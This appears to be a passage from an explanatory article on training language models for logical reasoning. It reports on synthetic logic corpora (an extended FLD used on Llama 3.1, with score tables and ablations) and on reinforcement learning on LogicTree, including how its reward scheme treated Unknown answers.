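In *Enhancing Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Principled Synthetic Logic Corpus*, Morishita, Morio and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3.1 on 100,000 items from an extended version of FLD. As in FLD, the facts combine words at random, and many of the distractors closely resemble real premises. For a real premise A → C, for example, the program may add (A ∧ B) → C, which is useless unless B is also given. The aim is to teach a model when it may not draw a conclusion.

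The researchers left the training corpora out of their tests. These are the average scores before and after:

| Model | Logic tests | Ordinary-language inference | MMLU (general knowledge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42.8 → 52.2 | 65.4 → 70.7 | 65.3 → 65.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57.4 → 66.1 | 73.7 → 76.1 | 78.7 → 79.5 |

The gains carried over to other tests, including ones where readers are supposed to use common knowledge. In one LogicNLI item, the premises are about Rhett and Vivian but describe only Vivian as confused. Before training, the larger model accepted the conclusion that Rhett is confused; afterward, it correctly answered neutral. It also came to accept that a woman who is dancing is moving, which it had previously called neutral. Apparently it could keep to the premises in the first case and still use common knowledge in the second.

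Morishita and colleagues had to protect the models' knowledge of real facts during training, using a method that keeps the weights close to their original values. Models trained without this method did worse than models with no extra training. The researchers suspect that the invented facts in the training data displaced real ones.

They also trained the smaller model on versions of the corpus with one feature removed. Removing the near misses lowered its logic score from 52.2 to 49.9 but slightly raised its score on ordinary-language inference, from 70.7 to 71.1. Cutting the vocabulary from about 100,000 words to 100 didn't change the average logic score, so near misses seem to matter more for logic than a large supply of strange facts. However, these averages don't separate the two errors, and the example about Rhett doesn't show how often the model now wrongly answers neutral.

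### Rewarding correct answers

Reinforcement learning can raise scores even faster. He and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 on LogicTree for 400 steps, and its accuracy rose from 13% to about 60%. They rewarded correct answers and also written reasoning that made the correct answer more probable. They report that the gains carried over to other logic tests and to AIME24, a set of competition mathematics problems.

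LogicTree has no Unknown items. A fully correct reply earned 2 points, a wrong one lost 1.5 and a missing one lost 2, so guessing was always at least as good as answering Unknown. This should reduce unwarranted Unknowns, but it doesn't reward a model for answering Unknown when a premise is missing. The training on damaged math problems in the previous section did reward models for saying that information was missing, but it somewhat lowered their accuracy on complete problems.

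A generator like QMFOL's could supply training items labeled True, False and Unknown in equal numbers. A model that always guessed True or False would then be right a third of the time, as would one that always answered Unknown.
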